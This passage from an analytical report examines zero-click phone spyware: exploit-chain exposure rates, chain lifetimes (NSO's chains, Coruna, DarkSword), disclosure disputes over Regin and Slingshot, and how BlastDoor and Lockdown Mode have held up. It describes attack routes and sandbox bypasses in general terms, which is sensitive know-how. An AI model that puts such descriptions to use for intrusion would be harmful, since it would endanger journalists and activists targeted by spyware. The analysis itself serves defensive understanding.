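Customers and agencies have the same number of chains, but about 17 of the exposed chains are from customers and two are from agencies. Someone who saw only the exposed chains might conclude that customers had nine times as many.

Customers also carried out 95% of the attacks in this example, so both explanations are correct. Customers attack far more people, and their exploit chains are far more likely to be discovered. The public record would show fairly well who attacks the most people, but it would reveal very little about who is able to attack a phone.

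### When one exposure leads to another

The calculation assumes each target is a separate chance of exposure, but a single weakness or precaution can affect the risk for every target of the same exploit chain.

Suppose half the chains in each group leave a trace investigators can find and have a 2% chance of exposure per target, while the other half leave no trace. The average is still 1%. Customers would now expect to lose about ten chains instead of 17, because half of their chains are safe however many people the customers attack. Agencies would still expect to lose about two. In the most extreme case, either every target of a chain exposes it or none does. Each chain then has a 1% chance of exposure whether its owner attacks ten people or 200, so customers are no more likely than agencies to lose a given chain.

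If a vendor reuses servers or code across chains, finding one chain can help investigators find the next, so its customers would lose more chains than the example predicts. An agency can avoid this by keeping its tools separate. If it doesn't, investigators might find nothing for years and then expose several of its chains in a single investigation.

### Agency attacks that came to light

Something similar happened to a Western government in 2020. Google's Project Zero and Threat Analysis Group found the government's hackers using 11 zero-days over nine months. Blechová's *Google shutting down an active counterterrorism operation (2020)* dates the first attacks to February 2020 and a second wave to October. The hackers used a watering hole, a website set up or altered to infect its visitors. It directed them to two servers with exploit chains for iPhones, Android phones and Windows computers.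 Because the target had to visit the website, this was not strictly a zero-click attack.

Schneier (2021), in *Google's Project Zero Finds a Nation-State Zero-Day Operation*, quotes MIT Technology Review's finding that the attackers were "Western government operatives" working on counterterrorism. The government's name never became public. The 11 flaws they used show that an agency can have a large stock of exploits that outsiders learn about only when they catch the agency using them. The flaws don't amount to 11 ways into a phone, because some were for Windows and a single attack can need several.

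The Russian case described by Lecigne shows that an agency can also use exploits that vendors used first. Between November 2023 and July 2024, attackers placed hidden code on two Mongolian government websites to attack iPhones, and later Android phones, that lacked the latest fixes. The iPhone exploit was triggered in exactly the same way as one Intellexa had used in September 2023. One of the Android exploits appeared to be adapted from NSO's, but it worked on only three versions of Chrome, while NSO's had worked on versions 107 to 124. Google doesn't know how the attackers got either exploit.

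Google linked the campaign to Russia's APT29 with moderate confidence, partly because the program that stole login cookies from iPhones had appeared in a suspected APT29 campaign in 2021. An investigator who had recovered only the iPhone exploit might have blamed an Intellexa customer. Some agency attacks could therefore be publicly recorded under a vendor's name, although The Record's *Google says Russian group targeted Mongolian government with exploits used by NSO* reports that this was the first time Google had seen APT29 use the same exploits as vendors.

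Other cases became public through officials, journalists or declassified files rather than through a captured exploit. Coppola (2024) writes in *Google Stop Burning Counterterrorism Operations* that in June 2016, Australia's signals intelligence agency hacked the phones of Islamic State fighters in Iraq and disabled the phones at chosen moments as Iraqi troops advanced. He doesn't explain how the agency got into the phones. Even an ambitious operation may not need a zero-click exploit. Panagiotopoulos cites an Associated Press report that Iran texted Israelis who were fleeing a missile strike, offering information about shelters through a link that installed spyware on Android phones.

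### What researchers choose to publish

Researchers sometimes find an agency's operation and say nothing for years. The best-documented example is Regin, a program for spying on computers. The Intercept (2014) reported that investigators had found it at the Belgian phone company Belgacom and in European Union systems, and linked it to the NSA and GCHQ, the American and British signals intelligence agencies.

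Ronald Prins, whose company Fox-IT removed Regin from Belgacom's network, said it had withheld details of the malware because "we didn't want to interfere with NSA/GCHQ operations", according to Techdirt's *Security Researchers Withheld Regin Malware Details For 'Global Security' Reasons* (2014). Others gave different reasons. Symantec had investigated Regin since the previous year but had only just become comfortable publishing. Kaspersky had tracked it for several years, then hurried out a report when a journalist's questions suggested that a competitor was about to publish. F-Secure said customers had asked it not to discuss what it found on their networks, according to Schneier's *Antivirus Companies Should Be More Open About Their Government Malware Discoveries*. Schneier guessed that the companies didn't want to publish an incomplete picture.

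The Regin case therefore proves that at least one Western company kept quiet to protect a Western operation, but not that the whole industry did. Some users were protected despite the silence, because Symantec's software had been blocking Regin since 2013.

In 2021, Google published exploits it had found and had the flaws fixed, but didn't disclose who was behind the attacks or whom they had targeted. Patrick Howell O'Neill of MIT Technology Review, quoted in Pixel Envy's *When Google Burned a U.S.-Allied Counterterrorism Operation*, wrote that Google's teams knew both. It was unclear whether Google had warned any government before publishing.

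Michael Coppola, a security researcher, thinks Google should not have exposed the operation. He argues that hacking terrorists' devices can prevent attacks and spares people from more dangerous work. American special forces once sent soldiers and Iraqi agents into internet cafés to secretly infect computers, and some of the agents were kidnapped and killed. Coppola's concern is reasonable, but he gives no evidence that Google's decision led to a death. He also accepts that Google's work can protect people; its Threat Analysis Group warned him when North Korean hackers targeted him in 2021.

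Google argued that fixing the flaws was always the right choice because somebody else would eventually use them, according to O'Neill's reporting quoted in Daring Fireball's *Google's Project Zero Exposed Zero-Day Bugs Being Exploited by Western Counterterrorism Agencies* (2021). The later attacks using the Mongolian websites support that concern, because a hostile government used exploits that matched or resembled those of vendors that sell to other governments.

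The same dispute arose in March 2018, when Kaspersky published a report on a spying campaign it called Slingshot. CyberScoop's *Kaspersky's 'Slingshot' report burned an ISIS-focused intelligence operation* cites current and former American officials who said the campaign was a US-led operation against Islamic State and al-Qaeda. Kaspersky, a Russian company, was in a legal fight with the US government at the time. Its founder, Eugene Kaspersky, replied that its software detects malicious code regardless of who wrote it or why, according to CyberScoop's *Eugene Kaspersky defends publishing 'Slingshot' report*.

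These cases are evidence against a general agreement to protect Western operations. Coppola criticised Google because it did not hold back. But publishing an exploit without naming the attacker adds zero-days to the public total without adding any to an agency's share. More than half of the zero-days in Google's 2025 count were not attributed to an attacker, and outsiders can't tell whether Google knows more about any of them than it has published.

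### Whether agencies need zero-clicks as much

An agency may have fewer exposed phone attacks because it has other ways to get the same information. The attackers who broke into Belgacom, a phone company, could have learned about many of its customers without attacking their phones. Charrier and colleagues found that just over half of the zero-day exploitation attributed to state espionage groups in 2025 involved security appliances and edge devices, such as the routers and firewalls that connect an organisation to the internet. Spyware vendors concentrated on phones and browsers.

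State groups probably do prefer attacking edge devices to attacking phones. Edge devices make up a large share of these groups' known attacks, and Google thinks its count is too low because the devices often lack the monitoring software that would reveal an attack. But investigators may be even worse at noticing attacks on phones, so the preference may be weaker than it looks.

An agency can also get useful data from a phone without a complete exploit chain. On the Mongolian websites, the iPhone exploit stole the browser's login cookies for email and other accounts, without taking over the rest of the phone or installing a lasting implant. That may be enough for an agency that mainly wants someone's email.

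Other information is harder to get without hacking the phone. A phone company can't read end-to-end encrypted messages crossing its network, and a router can't record a conversation in a room. Coppola points out that a hacked phone lets soldiers follow a target without being nearby, and can take the place of an agent at a meeting. An agency with many other sources probably needs fewer zero-click attacks, but it still has good reason to keep some exploit chains for people it can't reach any other way.

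### How much silence about agencies proves

How much we can learn from the absence of a discovery depends on how likely investigators were to notice an attack. Suppose they had never found a chain belonging to a particular agency. If the agency had 20 chains and used each against ten people, as in the earlier example, there would be a 13% chance of finding none. If it had only two chains, the chance would be 82%. Finding none would therefore be about six times as likely with two chains as with 20, which is moderate evidence that the agency has few.

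If the agency's targets were ten times less likely to expose a chain, because they never sought outside help or their governments kept quiet, the chance of finding none would be 82% with 20 chains and 98% with two. Finding none would then barely help distinguish a well-equipped agency from one with almost nothing. Nobody outside the agencies and their victims' governments knows which assumption is closer to the truth.

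A lack of exposures is better evidence against very widespread use. Even if each target had only a 0.1% chance of exposing an exploit chain, an agency that used the chain against 2,000 people would have an 86% chance of it being exposed, provided the exposures were independent. An agency that repeatedly attacked thousands of phones would therefore probably be noticed, though perhaps not quickly. Slingshot went undetected for six years, according to SC Media's *Slingshot APT campaign exposed after six years of sophisticated spying*, although it infected computers and routers rather than phones.

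The record therefore suggests that most victims of zero-click spyware are attacked by spyware customers, but it does not show that agencies rarely have such exploits or would hesitate to use one against a few important enough people.

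## How long an exploit chain lasts before it is burned

Agencies and spyware customers share a problem: an exploit chain that works today may fail tomorrow. Investigators may catch it, or the phone's maker may break it by accident in a routine update. Four intervals determine how long a chain stays useful and how much its loss hurts the attacker:

| Interval | What the attacker can still do |
|---|---|
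| First use to capture | Attack every phone the chain was built for |
| Capture to patch | Attack the same phones, although investigators now know about the chain |
| Patch to installation | Attack only phones that lack the update |
| Loss to replacement | Attack updated phones only with a different chain |

### Dates for seven iPhone chains

Investigators have published at least some dates for seven zero-click chains against iPhones. Six were NSO's, and a Paragon customer used the seventh to install Graphite. Investigators recovered attack files only for FORCEDENTRY and BLASTPASS, and identified the other five from traces on phones.

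| Chain | Earliest known use | When investigators found it | Apple's fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| KISMET | 2020 | Unknown | Unknown |
| FORCEDENTRY | By March 2021 | Files obtained in March 2021, sent to Apple on 7 September | 13 September 2021 |
| LATENTIMAGE | 17 January 2022 | October 2022 or later | Unknown |
| FINDMYPWN | June 2022 | October 2022 | Unknown |
| PWNYOURHOME | October 2022 | Between October 2022 and January 2023 | February 2023, possibly earlier |
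| BLASTPASS | Unknown | By September 2023 | September 2023 |
| Graphite's CVE-2025-43200 | January 2025 | Unknown | February 2025 |

FORCEDENTRY is the only chain with precise dates for both when Apple received it and when Apple fixed it, six days later. Before that, Citizen Lab had held the files for almost six months without recognising what they were, and NSO's customers could keep using the exploit during that time.

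The dates for the three chains of 2022 come mainly from Citizen Lab's *Triple Threat* (2023). Its researchers discovered FINDMYPWN in October 2022 while examining phones in Mexico with R3D, a digital rights group. Two of the victims worked for Centro PRODH, which represents people abused by the Mexican military. Pegasus was active on one of their phones on 22 June and reached the other the next day, so the chain had been in use for about four months before the researchers found it. They then used the traces to find PWNYOURHOME on other phones, and finally a single case of LATENTIMAGE from January 2022.

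It is less clear when these chains stopped working. Citizen Lab saw no PWNYOURHOME infections on iOS 16.1 or later, so iOS 16.1 may have blocked the exploit. In iOS 16.3.1, which Bitdefender dates to February 2023, Apple made the iPhone's smart home software reject certain messages from implausible senders.

Some of the chains may already have been n-days when investigators first saw them. The Hacker News (2023) describes all three chains of 2022 as using zero-days, but the one phone known to have been attacked with LATENTIMAGE was running an outdated version of iOS, and Citizen Lab reports zero-day use only for the other two chains. The Hacker News also reports that attackers used KISMET and FORCEDENTRY against Thai activists between October 2020 and November 2021, but not when they switched from one to the other.

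In the Graphite case, SecurityWeek dates the fix to February 2025, at least two months before Apple warned the journalists. Apple may have known about the attack while it was still under way, but the public dates do not show when Apple found out.

### Why these chains look short-lived

The known dates suggest that a chain lasts months rather than years. But the table leaves out any chains that nobody has discovered yet.

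Suppose attackers started using ten chains in January 2023. Five lasted six months and five will last six years. Someone who compiled a table in October 2026 would find only the five short-lived chains and calculate an average life of six months, when the true average is three years and three months.

The earliest known use can also be much later than the actual first use. LATENTIMAGE left so few traces that Citizen Lab found it on only one phone, and nobody can tell how long NSO's customers had been using it. By 2022 Pegasus was deleting more data from the iPhone's logs than before, which makes early infections harder to find.

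Missing short-lived chains cause a smaller error in the other direction. If an ordinary update breaks a chain after a month and nobody ever notices the attacks, its lifetime is not counted either. But it would take many such cases to cancel out a few missing chains that survived for years.

### RAND's estimate from a secret collection

Measuring lifetimes without this bias requires access to exploits that nobody has caught. RAND, an American research organisation, obtained data on such exploits from a group it called BUSBY. Some of the group's researchers had worked for governments, and governments used many of its products. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied 207 of the group's exploits from 2002 to 2016.

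The researchers counted an exploit's life from the day BUSBY found the flaw, or decided it was worth exploiting, until someone else made the flaw public. More than half of the flaws were still secret when the data ended in March 2016, so the researchers used statistical methods for incomplete lifetimes. They estimated an average life of 6.9 years, with a plausible range of 5.4 to 8.8 years. They also estimated that a quarter of exploits last less than 18 months and a quarter last more than nine and a half years.

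In a typical year, outsiders discovered and disclosed only about 5.7% of the flaws in the collection. Ablon and Bogart suggested that people who sell exploits may look for different flaws and use different methods than people who report flaws to be fixed.

These figures are old and cover many kinds of software, not phone spyware specifically. The data ended five months before Ahmed Mansoor received the links that exposed Trident. It came from one group, and BUSBY had withheld another 20 to 30 exploits as too sensitive. Only 127 of the 207 exploits had the dates needed for the estimate. The analysts mainly relied on 30 to 45 minutes of searching for public mentions of each flaw, and tested only a few exploits on current software. If a search missed a mention, or an update had removed a flaw without public notice, the exploit would seem to have lasted longer than it did.

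More importantly, the estimate is for a single flaw, and a chain needs several. Suppose a chain uses three independent flaws, each with an average life of 6.9 years and the same risk of discovery every year. If losing any one of them breaks the chain, it will last 2.3 years on average. With six such flaws, the average falls to about 14 months.

Targets cannot discover an exploit that nobody uses, and researchers told Ablon and Bogart that some privately held flaws go unused. A vendor whose customers attack thousands of people should expect to lose exploits faster. Even within BUSBY's collection, exploits bought from outsiders lasted only 1.4 years on average.

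### A much shorter estimate for phones

RAND later used public records to estimate the lifetimes of software flaws for the US Marine Corps, which wanted to know how often it would have to replace its cyber weapons. *Quantifying Vulnerability Lifespans for U.S. Marine Corps Joint Cyber Weapons*, by Tierney, Wilson and colleagues, includes 20 flaws in phones and phone apps. Half of them had an estimated operational time of 91 days or less. The average was 132 days, and the estimates ranged from two to 491 days.

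The difference from 6.9 years is partly due to the method. Tierney and colleagues usually couldn't find out when a flaw had entered the software, so they started counting at the last major update before its discovery. A flaw present through three major versions would count only from the latest one. Their sample also came from public lists of discovered flaws, so it has the same bias as the table of seven chains.

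Neither estimate gives the lifetime of a zero-click chain. Without data on chains that remain secret, any single average for agencies and vendors would be a guess.

### Attacks that continue after the fix

A fix protects a phone only once its owner has installed it. Attackers used NSO's PWNYOURHOME exploit against Stelios Kouloglou's outdated iPhone in March 2023, a month after Apple released the fix in iOS 16.3.1. Crash logs also show BLASTPASS attacks two months after Apple fixed that exploit.

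There is little good public evidence on how quickly most phones receive a particular fix. Particle.news' *Apple Confirms Targeted iPhone Spyware Attacks*, a summary of other outlets' reports, gives estimates of iOS 26 use ranging from under 20% to about 60% of iPhones after Apple released emergency fixes in December 2025. It says phones able to run iOS 26 had to upgrade to it to get those fixes. On the lowest estimate, most iPhones were still exposed, but the range is too wide to say how long half of them took to get the fixes. Android owners may wait longer, because Android can take months to include a fix that a chip designer has released.

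The infection of the Serbian student's phone may be the clearest recent example of an old exploit that still worked. Citizen Lab believes that the attackers used an iMessage exploit that no longer works as of iOS 18.4.1. Apple released that version in April 2025, at least seven months before the infection, which dates from December 2025 or January 2026.

The simplest explanation is that the student had not updated the phone since April. Citizen Lab advised installing updates, which is consistent with this, but did not publish the phone's iOS version. It also wrote that it "believes" Apple has patched the exploit, so other explanations are possible. For example, Apple's fix may have been incomplete and NSO may have found a way around it, or Citizen Lab may have matched the traces to the wrong exploit. In either case, an updated phone might not have been safe.

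If the phone was out of date, NSO's customer had good reason to use an old exploit. Apple had already fixed the flaw, so the customer would lose little if the exploit was discovered, and any newer chain would remain secret. But the customer may equally have had no newer chain. It is unclear which explanation is right, because nobody has published when attackers first used the exploit, which flaw it relied on, or whether investigators recovered its code.

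The delay in discovering the infection is better established. The Record reports that Apple warned the Serbian targets in August 2026, which was at least six months after the student's phone was infected. By then the exploit was apparently more than a year out of date.

### Coruna: old exploits with new owners

An entire collection of old exploits can also change hands. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) describes a kit of 23 iPhone exploits that form five complete chains. The kit could attack iPhones running iOS 13 (released in September 2019) through iOS 17.2.1 (December 2023). The target had to visit a website, so these were not zero-click attacks. The website identified the phone's model and software version, then sent exploits that matched.

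Google saw three different groups use the kit in 2025:

| When | User | Targets |
|---|---|---|
| February | A customer of a surveillance company | Selected people |
| Summer | A suspected Russian espionage group, which Google calls UNC6353 | Selected visitors to hacked Ukrainian websites |
| End of the year | Criminals operating from China | Any iPhone user who opened one of their fake financial websites |

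The surveillance company's customer was using old exploits. In February 2025, Google recovered one sent to a phone running iOS 17.2. Apple had fixed the flaw it used more than a year earlier, on 22 January 2024, but the customer was still using the exploit in what Google calls highly targeted operations.

By the end of the year, criminals were using the same exploits to steal money. Their spyware searched phones for bank details and the recovery phrases that give access to cryptocurrency wallets. An exploit that is too old to use against a careful official can still be profitable if criminals try it on everyone who visits a website.

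The criminals also exposed the kit by mistake when they put a test version online with the developers' internal names still in it. Google learned from this version that the kit was probably called Coruna, and collected a few hundred samples in total.

Who built Coruna is still unsettled, and Google does not name the surveillance company. Google says it is "unclear" how the kit spread but suspects an active market for second-hand exploits. The developers' notes are in native English, and two of the exploits rely on flaws also used in Operation Triangulation, an iPhone spying campaign that Kaspersky discovered in 2023. These clues don't identify the maker, because English-speaking developers can work for anyone and different teams can exploit the same flaw.

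In March 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA ordered federal agencies to fix three of the flaws that Coruna exploits, according to Ars Technica's *Feds take notice of iOS vulnerabilities exploited under mysterious circumstances* (2026). The order came more than two years after the release of iOS 17.3, which blocks the kit's newest browser exploit. Ars Technica reports that Apple had patched all of the flaws before Google saw anyone exploit them with Coruna.

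### DarkSword: repairing a chain one part at a time

A newer chain spread even faster. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026) describes a chain that used six flaws to attack iPhones running iOS 18.4 to 18.7, again through websites. In early November 2025 an unidentified group used it against people in Saudi Arabia through a fake Snapchat page. Later that month Google linked DarkSword attacks in Turkey to PARS Defense, a Turkish spyware vendor. Another of the vendor's customers used the chain in Malaysia in January. UNC6353, the suspected Russian group that had used Coruna, was using DarkSword against visitors to Ukrainian websites by December.

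When Apple fixed a browser flaw that DarkSword used, its developers replaced the browser exploit and kept the exploits for the rest of the attack. The first copy Google saw relied on a flaw that Apple had already fixed in iOS 18.6. A few days later, the same group was using a second browser exploit, which worked on iOS 18.6. Later that month, the group had a version for iOS 18.7.

The code also suggests that DarkSword was older than its first known use. DarkSword's update for iOS 18.6 did not account for iOS 18.7, which Apple had released two months before Google saw the attack. Google therefore thinks the developers may have written the update months before the group received or used it.

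Google reported the flaws to Apple in late 2025, and AppleInsider reports that Apple had patched all of them by 11 February 2026, about three months after Google first saw the chain. But DarkSword needed every stage to work, and earlier updates had already fixed both kernel flaws it used. Owners who installed those updates were protected against the full chain before February.

UNC6353 was still using DarkSword in March 2026, after the last fix. The group's copy supported only iOS 18.4 to 18.6, although other groups had been attacking iOS 18.7 since November. UNC6353 may have received an older copy, or may not have needed a newer one because enough of its targets had not updated their phones.

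### How quickly attackers replace what they lose

An attacker with a replacement exploit chain ready may lose no time. On 29 September 2022, spyware was active on a Centro PRODH phone that NSO's customer had attacked with FINDMYPWN. NSO's customers were using PWNYOURHOME in October, the month Citizen Lab first reported its findings to Apple. NSO had probably started work on the new chain well before then. One reason may have been that PWNYOURHOME also worked on iOS 16, whereas Citizen Lab saw FINDMYPWN only on iOS 15.

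After Apple fixed FORCEDENTRY in September 2021, the next known NSO zero-click chain was LATENTIMAGE, four months later. This gap doesn't show how long NSO took to replace FORCEDENTRY, because NSO may have had LATENTIMAGE the whole time, or other chains that nobody has found.

Coruna offers a longer view of replacement. It contained five exploits for the iPhone's browser engine, and each covered a different range of software versions:

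| Exploit's code name | iOS versions attacked | Version with Apple's fix |
|---|---|---|
| buffout | 13 to 15.1.1 | 15.2 |
| jacurutu | 15.2 to 15.5 | 15.6 |
| bluebird | 15.6 to 16.1.2 | 16.2 |
| terrorbird | 16.2 to 16.5.1 | 16.6 |
| cassowary | 16.6 to 17.2.1 | 16.7.5 and 17.3 |

Whenever Apple blocked one exploit, the next one covered the versions that followed, with no gap between iOS 13 and iOS 17.2.1. The table shows that at least one team could keep finding ways into the same part of the phone, however often Apple closed the last one. It does not prove that the developers could attack the newest iPhone throughout those four years, because they may have written some of the exploits later to reach people who had not updated.

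Writing an exploit can be quick once someone has found a suitable flaw. BUSBY's researchers took a median of 22 days to write one, and finished 71% of their exploits within a month. One in ten took more than 90 days, and the longest took 955. These times exclude the search for the flaw, and a phone chain needs several exploits that work together, so replacing a whole chain should normally take longer.

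### Why losing one chain may not end access

As a hypothetical example, suppose a chain lasts seven months on average and takes three months to replace. The attacker then has a working chain for seven months of every ten, or 70% of the time.

Now suppose the attacker has two chains that fail independently. Each is unavailable 30% of the time, so both are unavailable 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3), and the attacker can get in the other 91%. With three independent chains, that rises to about 97%.

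Burning a chain still forces its owner to spend money on a new one, and people who update their phones are protected from that attack. But if the attacker has a spare, that protection may not keep any one person safe for long. An attacker who wants one particular phone can also wait. In this example, an attacker with a single chain waits only three months on average after losing it.

The 91% is too high if the two chains share parts. If both use the same kernel exploit, for example, a single fix can disable both. If the two chains always fail together, the second adds nothing and the figure stays at 70%. NSO's 2022 chains may have had this weakness. FINDMYPWN and PWNYOURHOME both seem to have finished their attack through iMessage, and both started Pegasus through the same system program. Citizen Lab suspects that their iMessage stages were related. A government may be better protected against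 losing both chains at once if it buys them from different vendors.

In the Marine Corps study, Tierney and colleagues simulated a programme that developed 20 exploits, implants or other tools a year for many kinds of software and had to have at least five working at all times. They estimated the cost at roughly $125 million to $375 million over five years. In the harshest scenarios, each tool lasted only until the next minor software update, which for phones came every 20 days on average, and 100 tools over five years were not enough to keep five working. The cost figures are rough and the lifetimes are assumptions, but the exercise shows how a state can plan for losing exploits as it plans for using up ammunition.

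### What AI could change

AI systems that find flaws could shorten the life of an exploit chain by helping defenders find and fix a flaw it depends on. They could also help attackers find new flaws and replace a lost chain faster.

The reports of 2026 are better evidence of the first effect, but they do not prove it. Apple credited researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI in October, but this does not establish that an AI system found those flaws. Nobody has shown that any of Apple's fixes that autumn broke a spyware company's chain.

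Google noticed comments with emojis in the spyware that criminals installed with Coruna, and thought an AI model might have written them. That would be evidence that criminals used AI to write an implant, but it would not show whether AI found the flaws. Coruna's exploits were for software from 2023 and earlier.

In the invented example, the effect on access depends on which interval shrinks:

| Change | Chain lasts | Replacement takes | Access with one chain | Access with two independent chains |
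|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 months | 3 months | 70% | 91% |
| Defenders find flaws twice as fast | 3.5 months | 3 months | 54% | 79% |
| Attackers replace chains twice as fast | 7 months | 1.5 months | 82% | 97% |
| Both | 3.5 months | 1.5 months | 70% | 91% |

If both intervals halve, the attacker has access for the same share of the time. But each chain lasts half as long, so the attacker uses up 2.4 chains a year instead of 1.2. This costs more unless AI also halves the cost of a chain. That could push out weaker vendors while leaving a well-funded agency almost unaffected.

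AI could also help defenders find the flaws that attackers are hiding. Ablon and Bogart thought the overlap in their data might be small because the two sides used different methods. If both start to use similar AI systems, they may find more of the same flaws, and an exploit that might once have stayed secret for years could be discovered sooner.

Finding flaws faster helps least where phones are slow to get updates. A published fix helps attackers locate the flaw, and a system that can turn fixes into working exploits would put phones without the update at greater risk. Their owners could face more usable exploits even as the lifetime of zero-days fell.

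## How well phone defences have held

Fixing one flaw doesn't stop an attacker who has another, so phone makers have added defences meant to make whole groups of flaws useless, or at least much harder to exploit. Apple's are the best documented, and attackers or researchers have found ways past all the main ones.

### BlastDoor, a sandbox for reading messages

Until 2020, the iPhone program that managed incoming iMessages also read their contents. In iOS 14, Apple moved most of that reading into BlastDoor, the sandbox that FORCEDENTRY later avoided. Groß spent about a week reverse-engineering the new system and published the results in January 2021. He found that code inside BlastDoor couldn't connect to the internet, use hardware drivers or open most files, so an attacker who took control of BlastDoor would still need to escape the sandbox before stealing anything.

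Apple wrote much of BlastDoor in Swift, a programming language that prevents most memory errors. But BlastDoor still passed some data to older code without that protection. Silvanovich had found flaws in one part of that code, which unpacks pieces of program data. One layer of the sandbox, a filter on requests to the kernel, also still let every request through. Groß expected Apple to start enforcing the filter soon.

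Two other changes in iOS 14 made it harder for attackers to find code in the phone's memory. Previously, an attacker could send a malformed message that made the phone read a chosen address. The phone sent a delivery receipt if that address was in use, but if it wasn't, the program crashed and no receipt arrived. Each result could rule out about half of the remaining possibilities, so around 20 messages were enough to find the code (20 yes-or-no results can distinguish 2^20, or about a million, positions).

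After a crash of this kind, iOS 14 moves the code to a new address, which makes anything the attacker learned about the old address useless. With each crash, it also doubles the wait before the program restarts, up to about 20 minutes. Groß estimated that an attack relying on repeated crashes would take several hours to half a day instead of a few minutes.

BlastDoor did not keep NSO out for long. Citizen Lab believed that KISMET, NSO's iMessage exploit from 2020, did not work on iOS 14, but FORCEDENTRY did. It avoided BlastDoor because iMessage opened files presented as GIFs in a different program. Beer and Groß report that Apple closed that route with iOS 15 in September 2021.

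The following year, NSO attacked BlastDoor itself. Logs from a phone hacked with PWNYOURHOME show BlastDoor crashing while it processed PNG images, and the exploit then started Pegasus through another program. Citizen Lab could not work out how the exploit escaped the sandbox.

Even so, BlastDoor and the related changes probably made NSO's work harder. PWNYOURHOME and FINDMYPWN were the first zero-click exploits Citizen Lab had seen that attacked an iPhone through two separate features. Citizen Lab suggested that an attacker could use information from one program to attack another. NSO may have started going through HomeKit first because it could no longer locate code by crashing iMessage, but nobody outside the company has confirmed this.

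### What Lockdown Mode takes away

BlastDoor runs automatically on every iPhone, but the owner has to turn on Lockdown Mode, which Apple released with iOS 16 in 2022. Lockdown Mode removes features so that attackers can't reach the code behind them. According to Fortune (2022), Apple intended it for the "very few" users worried about spyware.

Several of the restrictions correspond to known methods of attack:

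| What Lockdown Mode restricts | A known attack by a similar route | Cost to the owner |
|---|---|---|
| Most types of message attachment | BLASTPASS, sent in Wallet passes | Many files sent by friends and colleagues don't arrive |
| Invitations to Apple services | PWNYOURHOME, which began with HomeKit | Some genuine invitations fail |
| Fast processing of website scripts | Browser exploits such as those in Coruna | Some websites become slow or stop working |
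| 2G and 3G connections | Intellexa's Triton, which pushes Samsung phones onto 2G | No signal where only older networks exist |

The third restriction can be the most noticeable. Browsers normally speed up a script by translating it into machine code as it runs. This requires permission to create new program code in memory, and an attacker can use that permission too. Lockdown Mode turns the translation off. Mynavi News' *iPhoneでロックダウンモードの偽装実験に成功* (2023) reports that this can reduce web app performance by up to 95%, which at worst would make a one-second task take 20 seconds.

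BGR's *Hackers Jailbreak iPhone In Lockdown Mode* says the mode also blocks FaceTime calls from anyone the owner hasn't called in the past 30 days, removes location data from shared photos and stops the phone from automatically joining insecure Wi-Fi networks. BGR says this makes the phone almost completely unusable. Citizen Lab, which urges people at risk to turn the mode on, mentions only "some usability cost".

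### Attacks that Lockdown Mode has stopped

The most direct evidence that Lockdown Mode works comes from people whom NSO's customers attacked with PWNYOURHOME. Some received warnings that Lockdown Mode had blocked attempts by strangers with Gmail and Yahoo addresses to "access a Home". The Hacker News called this the first publicly documented case of the mode protecting someone.

An Apple spokesperson quoted in gHacks' *Security experts say that Apple's Lockdown Mode blocked NSO spyware* said Lockdown Mode had blocked the attack before Apple or outside researchers knew about it. This is an important advantage over a software update, which can usually fix a flaw only after someone has found it.

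The warnings appeared only for a short time, but Citizen Lab saw no sign that NSO had stopped using the PWNYOURHOME exploit. NSO may have learned to recognise phones in Lockdown Mode and avoid triggering the warning. Citizen Lab had not seen the exploit succeed on a phone in Lockdown Mode.

That absence of successful attacks is weaker evidence than the warnings. Lockdown Mode needs iOS 16, and Citizen Lab saw no PWNYOURHOME infections on iOS 16.1 or later, whether or not the mode was on. Apple released iOS 16.1 in October 2022, the same month the exploit appeared, so the mode could have made a visible difference only on phones still running the first versions of iOS 16.

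Citizen Lab believed that Lockdown Mode blocked the BLASTPASS attack, and Apple's security engineers confirmed it. This is plausible because the attack arrived in a type of attachment that few people need. But they were assessing a known exploit, not reporting that someone with the mode on was attacked and escaped infection. Beer notes that BLASTPASS worked on iOS 16.6, the newest version at the time, so the mode would have protected people who could not yet install a fix.

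Google Threat Intelligence Group found that the Coruna exploit kit stopped its attack if the phone was in Lockdown Mode or the owner was browsing privately. Google does not explain why. The developers may have wanted to avoid cautious people who might notice the attack and report it. The browser exploits may also have needed features that Lockdown Mode turns off, but private browsing is less likely to break an exploit because it mainly stops the browser from keeping a history.

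In either case, the owner was safe from that copy of Coruna. If the exploits could not work, the protection would last until someone wrote better ones, but if the developers were only being careful, a customer who badly wanted one person's data might remove the check.

SC Media reports that Pegasus and Predator attacks documented by Citizen Lab and Amnesty International also failed to get through Lockdown Mode. It quotes Patrick Wardle, an Apple security specialist, as saying the mode "kills entire delivery mechanisms" because it blocks most attachments and restricts the browser.

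### What the lack of known infections proves

In March 2026 Apple told TechCrunch that it was "not aware of any successful mercenary spyware attacks" on a device in Lockdown Mode, according to MacRumors' *Apple Says No iPhone in Lockdown Mode Has Ever Been Hacked* (2026). That title goes further than Apple did, as does Citizen Lab's *‘Unprecedented’ Number of Apple Users Received Recent Spyware Alert*, which states that Apple has yet to see anyone's device hacked with the mode on. Apple's statement covers only mercenary spyware, not tools that agencies build themselves.

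This is less reassuring if few targets use Lockdown Mode. gHacks reports that Bill Marczak of Citizen Lab worried many people would not turn it on. Nobody has published the share of spyware targets who use it.

Suppose the mode made no difference at all. Investigators who confirmed infections on a number of iPhones would then expect some of those phones to have had it on. The chance that none did would be:

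| Share of targets using Lockdown Mode | 50 infected phones examined | 200 infected phones examined |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 61% | 13% |
| 5% | 8% | Less than 0.01% |
| 10% | 0.5% | Almost zero |

If only 1% of targets used Lockdown Mode, finding that none of 50 infected iPhones had it on would prove very little. If 10% used it, the same finding would be strong evidence that the mode either stops attacks or deters attackers. The calculation can include only iPhones infected since the mode became available, and it assumes that investigators are equally likely to examine protected and unprotected phones. People who use the mode may be more likely to ask for help, which would make the lack of known infections stronger evidence.

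Attackers may also avoid protected phones because a failed attempt could expose an expensive exploit. A website can often recognise Lockdown Mode by testing for the features it removes, as Coruna apparently did. Avoidance protects the owner as well as a technical barrier does if the attacker has other targets. It would be less dependable for someone whose phone an agency particularly wants to access.

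A successful attack could also go unnoticed, because Apple can count only the infections it learns about, and an exploit chain that could defeat Lockdown Mode would probably belong to a skilled attacker who used it sparingly. There is therefore good evidence that Lockdown Mode has protected people from known vendors' exploits, but that evidence is a poor guide to what the best-equipped agencies can do.

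### Lockdown Mode on an infected phone

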